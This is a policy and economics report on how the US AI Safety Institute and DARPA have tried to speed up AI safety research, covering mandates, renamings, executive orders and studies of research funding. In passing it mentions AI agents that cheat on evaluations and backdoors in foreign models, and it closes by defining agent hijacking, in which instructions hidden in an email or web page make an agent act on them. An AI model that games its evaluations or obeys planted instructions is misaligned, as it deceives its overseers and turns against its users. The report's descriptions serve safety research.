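# How the US AI Safety Institute and DARPA Have Tried to Speed Up AI Safety and Security Research

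## What the two agencies are and what they were asked to do

The US AI Safety Institute is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff test the most capable AI models and write guidance on how to test them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities, companies and laboratories to attempt high-risk research for the US military. The White House has looked to the Institute since 2023 for faster technical work on making advanced AI safe and secure. In July 2025 it explicitly instructed DARPA to contribute too, though DARPA had already funded related research for years. The Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This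 report calls it "the Institute" throughout.

### How a standards agency works

NIST specialises in measurement. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their own readings, and writes technical guidance that anyone may use. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation that works with NIST on AI, describes the agency's mission as promoting American innovation and competitiveness through "measurement science, standards, and technology", and does not mention enforcement. Congress gave NIST the job of writing a guide to managing the risks of AI, and the House Science Committee (2026) describes the resulting AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary.

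On November 24, 2026, for example, the Institute published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives advice on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The Institute invited comments until February 22, 2027, giving companies, academics and other agencies 90 days to object before the staff revise the text. That is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months, but people who have argued over a document are more likely to use it. NIST has to rely on voluntary use because developers can ignore the final version without breaking a rule or being fined.

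Guidance can still gain force when a body with more power adopts it. A department that buys software can make a test a condition of sale, and a regulator can ask for the same test when applying an existing law. According to NIST, the Institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement.

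### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA dates from 1958, and its purpose is to keep the US military technically superior, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In his Senate testimony as acting director, *Defense Innovation and Research*, Walker (2017) traced the agency's origin to the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Highnam (2021), then deputy director, told the Senate in *Defense Innovation and Research* that the agency's job is to "anticipate, create, and demonstrate" breakthroughs. Its job does not include writing guidance for general use.

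DARPA organises its research into programmes, each run by one programme manager. It hires these managers from universities, companies and government laboratories for terms of roughly three to five years, so they have limited time to get results. A manager picks a problem and then has to persuade the agency's leadership to fund work on it. To do this, managers still answer a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s. They must explain in plain words what they are trying to do, how people do it today, where that falls short, what is new in their approach, and who cares. They must also say what the work will cost, how long it will take, and how its success will be tested midway and at the end.

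To answer the question about exams, a manager has to set a measurable goal. A manager who wants more robust image recognition might ask for a system that, within eighteen months, correctly names nine objects in ten while an attacker alters the picture, compared with three in ten for today's systems (the figures are invented). DARPA publishes the goal and invites bids. It usually pays several teams, which it calls performers, to try different methods on the same problem. Work proceeds in phases, and at the end of a phase the manager can drop a performer that has missed its targets, or close the programme.

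When DARPA's funding for a project ends, a military service, a company or a standards body has to take over the result. This step is called transition, and good research can fail there. DARPA cannot order anyone outside the military to adopt the research it funds.

The method has a high reputation. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta write that DARPA is widely recognised as a highly successful research agency and is credited with advances in electronics, computing and robotics. This credit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on famous successes and doesn't show whether another funder would have paid for the same work a year or two later. Frontier AI also differs from electronics and robotics in an important way, since the leading AI companies now have models and computing power that the universities DARPA usually funds do not.

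NIST is well placed to get existing methods into common use but badly placed to invent new ones. DARPA is good at inventing them. The case for joining the two is obvious, and the White House asked for this in 2025.

### Safety, security and some other terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as models improve. A safeguard is any technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions for making weapons, or a monitor that tracks what an AI agent does on a computer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

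Safety is about harm from a system's own behaviour or from its misuse, while security is about harm from attacks on the system or through it. If a coding agent deletes a company's records because it misread an instruction, that is a safety failure. If it sends the records to an outsider because of text the outsider planted on a web page, that is a security failure. The two overlap when someone gets a chatbot to write malicious software, which misuses the chatbot and attacks another system through it. Officials file such cases under either heading. Biological and chemical weapons cause the most confusion. Safety researchers count help with building them as misuse, and so as a safety problem, while government documents list it under national security. An office can therefore drop "safety" from its name and keep much of its safety work.

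DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes what the agency wants from three research areas that recur in its instructions. Interpretability research explains why an AI system behaves as it does, and DARPA wants explanations that an operator can act on in the field. AI control, in DARPA's sense, covers techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent and let people correct it. DARPA first wants verifiable evidence that a model stays within set bounds, and eventually wants to keep people in charge of much more capable systems. (Many safety researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for precautions that would hold even if the model were working against its overseers.) Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks it. DARPA specifies "a thinking adversary", one who changes tactics when the defence changes, which is much harder to resist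 than a fixed list of known attacks.

### The Institute's mandate under Biden

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which gave NIST a series of tasks on testing and guidance. The administration established the Institute the following month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The Institute was set up without a statute, which let it start quickly but also let any later administration change its duties without asking Congress.

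The one mandatory part of the order required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The Institute itself could not require anything of companies, so it got access to models by agreement, beginning in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI (Waters, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

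Biden turned this practice into a standing assignment on October 24, 2024, with a National Security Memorandum, a presidential directive to the agencies concerned with defence and intelligence. The memorandum, archived in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), made the Institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's public release. It also required Commerce to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified testing before release. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2024) that this capability was meant to last, whereas the 2023 order had asked for many one-time reports and initiatives.

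The memorandum also divided the work. The Institute would assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's capacity to act on its own. The Department of Energy kept responsibility for nuclear risk, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. Where appropriate, the voluntary tests would also cover risks to civil rights, including discrimination and threats to privacy and freedom of expression.

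R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum* lists three duties besides testing: issuing guidance for developers on managing risk, developing benchmarks for measuring what models can do, and passing the government's recommendations for reducing risk on to companies. The last comes closest to speeding up a safeguard directly, since a developer that learns of a flaw from the government can fix it before release. The guidance was due within 180 days. JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* gives the deadline as April 22, 2025, three months into the next presidency.

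One practical obstacle remained. A standards agency employs few people who know how to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and those who do know tend to sit in other departments, often behind security clearances. In November 2024 the Institute formed a body to reach them, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Commerce Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the Institute as chair. The first members came from

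- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- the Department of Energy, along with ten national laboratories that it oversees;
- the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to lend experts and equipment, develop new evaluation methods together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in fields from nuclear security to critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the October memorandum. CAISI was still convening the group in May 2026, under the next administration, and said that evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback through it.

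### The 2025 renaming

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but the Institute remained. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept "Safety" in the title and left the office with largely the same responsibilities. The final version, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, dropped "Safety" and named the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

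The listed duties changed less than the rhetoric suggests. The table compares the October 2024 testing assignment, as AGORA records it, with the mission the Commerce Department announced in June 2025.

| Subject | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with industry | Primary point of contact | Primary point of contact |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |
| Misuse risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | The same three, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
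| The system's own behaviour | System autonomy | Not named |
| Civil rights, privacy, bias | Included where appropriate | Not named |
| Foreign AI systems | Outside the testing assignment | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, malign influence |

Lutnick also asked the office to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. Both tasks add to the same staff's work, and neither helps develop safeguards sooner.

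Paulo Carvao, commenting the next day, saw a continued commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation. Carvao (2025) also found Secretary Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them. That seems fair. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had described the office in terms of safety, as a place where somebody could ask "Is this a safe model?" He had added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, "we're not going to regulate it".

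The most substantive change is that system autonomy is no longer among the named risks. The word "demonstrable" also shifts the focus from harms that researchers expect from later models to harms that a tester can show today. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and the staff have not treated it as closed. The Institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which concerns how systems behave on their own, even if the research is filed under another heading.

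### The Action Plan and DARPA's assignment

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended steps for federal agencies. The step that concerns DARPA, as recorded in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is to "launch a technology development program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency". The programme is meant "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", with the Institute and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, as collaborators. The recommendation sets no budget or deadline. DARPA and NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, ten months later.

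The plan argued that engineers understand large language models in outline but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes its behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The purpose of the request was therefore to make AI fit for national security work. Better interpretability would also help civilian users, but a programme can meet the plan's goal by getting AI into military use sooner without making the public any safer from the models that companies sell.

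The plan confirmed the Institute's June mission and added to it. The Institute was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of rival states. It was also to publish assessments of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and for meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. The Institute would support work that other departments would share or lead, including technical standards for high-security data centres, a centre for exchanging information on threats to AI systems, and a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

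Some of this work is clearly relevant to safeguards. Finding a backdoor in a foreign model protects people who were about to install it, and shared test methods spare each agency from developing its own. Measuring how closely a chatbot follows the Chinese government's positions does much less for safety, and it takes time from the same evaluators. To address the shortage of staff, the plan recommended that agencies, including the Institute, prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

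### Changes in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It orders a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and gives the director of the NSA, rather than the Institute, the power to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer such a model for government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of this arrangement. The officials they consult include the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, but the order never names the Institute. The order also rules out any reading that would create a licence or a mandatory approval for new models.

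This was only a partial reversal, because the 2024 memorandum had already left classified testing to other agencies and the Institute kept its lead on unclassified work. In October 2026 Channel NewsAsia reported that the White House planned to bring three of the Institute's senior officials under closer direction, but still described the Institute as playing a role in the framework for testing models before release. In cybersecurity, where the evidence of danger from frontier models is now strongest, an intelligence agency now sets the threshold for which models deserve the government's closest attention.

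The second renaming changed little besides the name. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the Action Plan that he disliked the word "artificial". The new term implies no level of ability, because the order defines SI as whatever existing law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies need not change older documents. The Institute took its third name that autumn, and the six tasks on its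 NIST page repeat those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What would count as speeding things up

The agencies' work succeeded if a safeguard arrived earlier, worked better or spread further than it would have without them. Showing that it arrived earlier requires dates, such as the week in which a developer repaired a flaw that government testers had reported. Showing that it worked better requires a measurement before and after, such as the share of attacks that still succeed. To show that it spread further, one has to count the companies or agencies that adopted a method and weren't already about to.

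Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the agency, which economists call the counterfactual. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and other governments and private donors fund more. If the Institute finds a weakness that the developer's staff would have found a week later, the gain is one week. The gain could be years if DARPA funds a technique that no company had a commercial reason to attempt, provided that somebody then adopts it.

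## Economic arguments and statistical studies of government research funding

Economists have tried for decades to work out what would have happened without a government research programme. They call it crowding in when public money leads companies to spend more of their own on research, and crowding out when companies spend less because the government is paying. The case for public money in AI safety begins with the claim that companies left to themselves would spend too little on safeguards.

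### Why companies may underfund safeguards

A company weighs the cost of a research project against its own gains. Suppose a developer could build a better filter against requests for help with biological weapons for $10 million (all figures are invented). The filter would save the developer $6 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Rivals would copy the method and save a total of $5 million, and people who don't use the product would avoid $20 million in expected harm. The filter would be worth $31 million in total, but the developer would lose $4 million by building it.

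When a company's research benefits its rivals, the gain is a spillover, and when it benefits outsiders, the gain is an externality. Economists commonly hold that society gains much more from research than the company that pays for it, and that governments should therefore subsidise it. This argument is weaker for research on accuracy, because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts and can switch, so a developer earns back much of what it spends. It is stronger for safeguards that protect other people, since few customers would pay extra for a chatbot because it refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safeguards, because a developer that holds back a model for two more months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay.

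Secrecy is a separate problem, and grants don't help with it. A developer can't build a test around a classified weapon design or attack method, however much it spends. The remedy is to have people with security clearances examine the model, which was the purpose of the Institute's TRAINS Taskforce.

Research grants like DARPA's address spillovers better than they address harm to outsiders. The government can pay for a method that every developer can then use, but even if the method is free, a developer still has to pay to run it and accept that it will annoy some customers. Making companies liable for harm, or refusing to buy models that lack the safeguard, would change developers' incentives more directly than a grant would.

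### Reasons to doubt that public money helps

AI companies already have strong reasons to make their products reliable. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if a stranger can take control of the agent with a sentence hidden in an email. Companies that want to sell agents to banks therefore have to work on adversarial robustness and on getting systems to do what people ask, whether or not DARPA pays. Those are two of the three research areas the White House assigned to DARPA in 2025. Companies have less commercial reason to work on protection against rare catastrophes, or on explanations of a model's reasoning that customers never request.

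Public money can also pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argued that the government should reward its programme managers for choosing socially useful projects that need a subsidy, rather than projects that firms would have carried out alone. He thought this would be difficult to do in practice. Managers look good when their projects succeed, and the projects most likely to succeed are often ones that a company would gladly have funded.

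A third objection is that when the government suddenly pays for more research, part of the new money goes to higher pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of trained scientists changes slowly, so laboratories bid for the same staff. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases. That makes a general boom in engineering pay a less likely explanation.

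Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research funding may be 30 to 50% too high. Government funding also raises researchers' wages at companies that get no public money, so research becomes more expensive for them and they do less of it.

The objection has some force here because experienced AI safety researchers are scarce. A grant that lets a university hire someone from a company's safety team only moves the work, while one that draws in a physicist or a software engineer from outside adds a researcher to the field. The hardest case to judge is a researcher who leaves a team that makes models more capable. Someone worried mainly about safety would call that a gain even if the total amount of AI research stayed the same. The White House might disagree, because it wants American AI to be faster as well as safer.

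The obvious remedy for a scarcity of researchers is to train more of them. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) argued that US policymakers had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would produce enough of them. DARPA's university grants subsidise both demand and supply, since professors use them to hire doctoral students. But a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably not finish until around 2031, and people want safeguards soon.

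### When the DARPA model should work

Other parts of the US government have copied DARPA over the past two decades, most prominently the Department of Energy with its Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) examines what these copies must reproduce and where the model is suitable. It identifies two organisational essentials: administrative flexibility, and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them while they run.

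They also said the model suits research that serves a mission, where the technology is at the start of its S-curve and the existing system for producing innovations is inefficient. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. Private investors tend to arrive once progress has sped up, so a public funder makes the most difference before then.

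AI safety meets these conditions unevenly. The mission is clear enough in general terms, but a DARPA manager also has to set a measurable goal. That is fairly easy for adversarial robustness, where the manager can measure the share of attacks that succeed. It is much harder for interpretability, because researchers do not agree on how to tell a correct explanation of a model's behaviour from a merely plausible one. A manager might settle for a substitute, such as whether operators who read the explanation can predict the system's next mistake. Funded researchers would then work towards the substitute, which is useful only if it was well chosen.

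The S-curve condition supports funding research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems more capable than today's, since both fields are young. It counts against paying for another filter or red-teaming service, since companies already sell these.

The innovation system around AI safety is inefficient. University researchers have ideas that they can't test on the best models, and company researchers have results that their employers may not publish. DARPA managers are good at bringing together groups that would not otherwise work together, but they can't make a company open its model. A programme could therefore meet every condition on the list and still produce methods that nobody has tried on a frontier system.

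A frontier model may be out of date long before a programme manager's term ends, so the authority to stop or redirect a project halfway through is more useful in AI than in most fields, provided that managers use it. Anna Goldstein, who co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, told the University of Cambridge that DARPA's funding model is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there is no evidence it would work well for funding general science. Her warning would apply to a programme that paid for whatever AI safety research universities proposed.

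### Does defence research money crowd in private money?

The US Department of Energy helped to pioneer the lithium-ion battery in the 1970s, but the economist Dyevre notes that many people regard such success stories as cherry-picked. Statistical studies avoid this problem by also counting failures.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), the study closest to DARPA's work, examines whether government research funding, especially for defence, leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research. One of its two datasets covers 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009. The other follows more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015 and records which received defence research subsidies.

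Simply comparing public and private spending would mislead, because governments choose whom to fund. If they rescue struggling industries, public money will go where private spending is falling, and it will look harmful even if it helps. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks rather than with an industry's prospects. Some industries always depend on this money more than others, with aerospace getting a great deal and textiles very little. The economists predicted each industry's funding by multiplying its country's defence research budget by the industry's share, which they estimated from US and French records. They then used only the part of public funding that tracked this prediction.

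The elasticity here is the percentage change in private research spending that follows a 1% change in public research spending. It was 0.518 across the rich countries, so 10% more public money for an industry led to about 5% more private money the next year. Among French firms it was 0.119. Both estimates are positive, which suggests that public funding increases private research spending, an effect called crowding in.

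The amount of private research that an elasticity implies for each public dollar depends on how much each side already spends. At the average spending levels in the international data, the elasticity of 0.518 implies $6 of extra private research for each extra public dollar. In US aerospace, where the government already paid for nearly half of companies' research in 2002, the same elasticity implies only about 64 cents. The French figure is €0.85 per public euro. The $6 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much private research a given programme will attract.

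The French estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.069, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.25, so it does not rule out a small amount of crowding out. The international estimate is further from zero, but its interval is also wide, from about 0.12 to 0.92.

Moretti and colleagues tested the most obvious rival explanation, that companies spent more on research because they expected more military sales, as aircraft makers might have done after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If so, private research spending should also rise with military spending on things other than research. They found no such link for equipment purchases or the military wage bill, but could not rule out that expected sales played some part.

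They also looked at whether companies had merely relabelled other spending as research to collect subsidies. Relabelling would not raise productivity, but productivity did grow faster where defence funding had raised research spending. An AI company could similarly describe ordinary product testing as safety research. Productivity figures wouldn't show whether it had done so, and an evaluator would have to examine the safeguards themselves.

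The economists' international data do not fit well with Goolsbee's conclusion about wages. The number of research workers rose considerably with public funding and their pay rose less, as one would expect if people can move in from other industries or countries. But this result comes from the plain comparison. When the economists applied their defence-budget method, the international estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The effect on pay is still uncertain, and for AI it depends on how fast people from neighbouring fields can learn to do useful work.

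The public money in these estimates is money that companies spent. When Moretti and colleagues added government funding for universities and public laboratories to the calculation, they found no significant effect on companies' own research. DARPA funds universities as well as companies, and the estimates give no reason to expect that its university grants will attract private money, though the grants may still produce good science.

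The government can also pay companies for research through tax credits. Moretti and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of replacing the US research tax credit, which cost $11.3 billion, with grants of the same cost. They estimated that the credit raised research spending by about $14.2 billion and that the grants would raise it by about $30.7 billion, though they acknowledge great uncertainty about these numbers. Another drawback of a tax credit for safety research is that companies would decide what counted as safety.

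### A worked example

In this illustrative calculation, every input except the elasticities is an assumption. Suppose DARPA spends $40 million on AI safety research in one year. Suppose also that a university researcher costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, and that a researcher paid at the rate of a leading AI company costs $1 million. This budget would fund 160 researcher-years at the lower cost or 40 at the higher one.

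Applying an elasticity also requires knowing how much the government and companies already spend. Suppose the government spends $200 million a year on this kind of research and companies spend $1 billion. The programme then raises public spending by 20%. Private spending rises by about 2.4%, or $24 million, using the French elasticity of 0.119, and by about 10.4%, or $104 million, using the international elasticity of 0.518.

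| Money counted | Researcher-years at $250,000 | Researcher-years at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's $40 million | 160 | 40 |
| With $24 million of added private money | 255 | 64 |
| With $104 million of added private money | 574 | 144 |

The highest figure in the table is fourteen times the lowest for the same public spending. A mixed case is more realistic than any in the table. If the programme hires at university rates and companies add $24 million at their own rates, the total is 184 researcher-years, and most of the gain comes from the public money.

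Higher pay would reduce these numbers. If Goolsbee is right that the usual estimates are 30 to 50% too high, the programme's own 160 researcher-years would fall to between 107 and 123.

The result depends most on the assumption about private spending. If one counts all the research that AI companies do, at $100 billion a year, instead of $1 billion for safety alone, the smaller elasticity implies that a $40 million programme draws out an implausible $2.4 billion of private money. The formula fails here because Moretti and colleagues estimated their elasticities from industries in which public money was a noticeable share of the total, and in frontier AI that share is tiny.

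### Naming the product or leaving it open

A funder has to decide how much to spend and how precisely to describe what it wants. The US Air Force ran something close to an experiment on the second choice in its part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms to develop technology. In its Conventional contests, officials described a specific product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 they also held Open contests, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

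Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the resulting ranking decided who won. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, and the researchers followed them until early 2023. The table gives the effect of winning an Open award on the chance of each outcome.

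| Outcome | Increase, percentage points | Increase relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | 11.4 | 69% |
| Later venture capital investment | 12 | 178% |
| A patent | 8.9 | 79% |
| A highly original patent | 7 | 194% |

Winning a Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme. Policymakers regard this as a fault because the money keeps going to the same firms.

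Howell and colleagues found evidence that the format of Open contests mattered, not just the kind of firm that applied. Open contests attracted younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, but the gains did not come only from young or small firms. Open awards also worked for firms that had earlier applied to Conventional contests, and Conventional awards did raise patenting when officials had described the topic more loosely.

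A DARPA programme falls between the two formats, since the manager sets the goal but leaves the method to the bidders. These results favour describing the problem loosely. A call for any technique that lets an operator foresee an AI system's failures would leave room for ideas the manager has never heard of. Asking instead for a filter with a set error rate on a published list of attacks would exclude most of those ideas, and the list would soon be out of date.

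Howell and colleagues say an Open award helped a start-up partly by showing investors that the military might become a large customer, which limits how far their results can be generalized. Their example is the defence company Anduril, which won its first government contract through an Open contest in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. A small firm selling tools to monitor AI agents could benefit in the same way, but a frontier AI developer has no trouble attracting investors and would gain little from such a signal. The small-business programme also has no classified projects, so the results do not cover research that starts from secret intelligence about threats.

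### Energy start-ups and the valley of death

ARPA-E is the nearest thing to a test of the DARPA model outside defence. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein et al., 2020) compares 25 start-ups that received ARPA-E's first awards in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by another Department of Energy office, and other clean-energy start-ups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports that the comparison groups contained 1,262 companies in total.

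The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others, after the researchers controlled for other known influences on patenting. Goldstein and her co-authors also compared business success, measured by venture capital funding, survival, and whether a company had been acquired or gone public. On these measures, the ARPA-E start-ups did better than only the rejected applicants. That advantage may have little to do with the grant, since reviewers presumably turned down the weaker companies. The study had no cutoff like the Air Force's to separate the effect of the money from the reviewers' judgement, and 25 companies is a small sample.

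The study concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the stage at which a technology works in the laboratory but nobody will pay to bring it to full scale. DARPA calls this step "transition".

People who had worked on ARPA-E disputed the measures. David Danielson, its first programme director, told Physics Today that the study had missed $230 million of venture capital, and that companies often get bought because they have failed. The study also left out firms that grew from ARPA-E's university grants, including the battery maker QuantumScape, then about to go public at a value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that she and her colleagues had counted only companies that existed when the awards were made, so that they would be comparing similar companies. Norm Augustine, who chaired the report that led to ARPA-E, gave the patents little weight because some inventors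 file four or five where one would do. Arun Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job had never been to create businesses.

Majumdar's defence is reasonable for an energy agency but less reassuring for AI safety, because a safeguard protects nobody until a developer puts it into a product. Clean-energy inventions had a possible market, which governments could enlarge with a carbon tax or their own purchases. A better method of interpreting AI models may have no buyers outside half a dozen companies.

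### How far the benefits spread

The market-failure argument depends on spillovers being large, and economists have tried to measure them. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so similar firms receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the work, Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's grant topics to classes of patents. This let them look for extra patents in the relevant technologies, whoever had filed them, without relying on inventors to cite the work they had drawn on.

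For each patent by a grant recipient, other inventors who benefited from the research produced three more. A study that counted only the recipients' patents would have missed three-quarters of the total. This finding is the best statistical support for the claim that a company can't capture most of the value of its research. It also suggests that the ARPA-E comparison may understate the agency's achievements.

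About 40% of the spillovers went abroad. For safety this is mostly a gain, since someone can use a badly protected foreign model against Americans too, though officials who fund research to help American industry may regard it as a loss. Moretti and colleagues likewise found that public research funding in one country increased private research in the same industry in other countries.

Many of the spillovers were also in technical areas different from the ones the grants were for. This is more troubling for AI safety. A researcher who works out how a model represents information may help others detect deception, but may also help them build a stronger model. Both would count as benefits in patent data. A funder who cares about safeguards has to ask which uses will come first, and the energy studies don't help answer that question.

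The funded firms were small, since the federal small-business programme is open only to companies with fewer than 500 employees. The University of Oregon's *The Spillover Effect of R&D Funding* describes the study as a way to trace how technology developed in one firm benefits others. AI companies guard some of their methods closely. Government-funded safety research would spread about as well as the energy research only if its results were open and others had the models and computing power to use them.

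### The wartime example

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that the Manhattan Project is the wrong example to follow, although people often call for a new one when they want research done quickly. The atomic bomb was one of dozens of programmes under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which led the wider American research effort in the Second World War. Gross and Sampat argue that several features of the Office's work remain relevant, especially in a crisis, but they caution against generalising from the war to other settings.

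The historical evidence gives no estimate of how much sooner any invention arrived, and nobody can separate the effects of the office's methods from those of the war. Scientists left their ordinary work because of the war, manufacturers accepted government direction, and the armed forces wanted results at once. The sharpest contrast with AI safety is in this demand for results. The armed forces were waiting for improvements to radar, whereas a university group that improves an AI safeguard today has to persuade a company that is busy with its next product to use it.

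Wartime research is still a useful precedent for one situation, the aftermath of a disaster or near-disaster caused by an AI system. The government might then get the cooperation it now lacks, and it would be better prepared if it had already paid for methods that were ready to use.

### Applying these results to a few rich companies

Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public money might draw in private money, and these reasons do not apply equally to frontier AI. One is that some firms can't borrow enough to pay for their research, and a grant relieves the shortage. This probably matters a good deal for the small firms in the energy and Air Force studies, but hardly at all for a company that raises billions of dollars from investors. A $10 million grant to such a company would most likely pay for work it had already planned.

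Another reason is that research has large fixed costs, and once the government has paid for a laboratory, further projects become worthwhile. AI safety research has some fixed costs that even rich companies would rather not bear alone. Testing whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus requires a secure laboratory, specialists and volunteers, and every developer needs roughly the same test. If the government built one shared laboratory, companies might run more tests than they do now. Universities face the same problem with computing power, which they need to study large models.

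The remaining reason is spillovers between firms. The results from energy should apply best here, as long as the findings are published. The energy results suggest that a dollar does more when spent on an open method than when spent inside one company.

These economists counted patents, contracts, investment and research spending over a period of years, but none measured whether results arrived sooner, which is what matters for safeguards. A rise in patents could mean that inventions arrived earlier, that there were more of them, or only that inventors sought patents more often. This may matter little in energy, because a better battery is still useful if it comes two years late. But AI developers replace their models several times in two years, and a safeguard designed for one generation may not work on the next.

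## The Institute's controlled experiments and measurement methods

The Institute's technical staff can measure a safeguard directly by attacking an AI agent in a simulated office and counting how often the attack works. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published on January 17, 2025, reports their experiments of this kind. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them.

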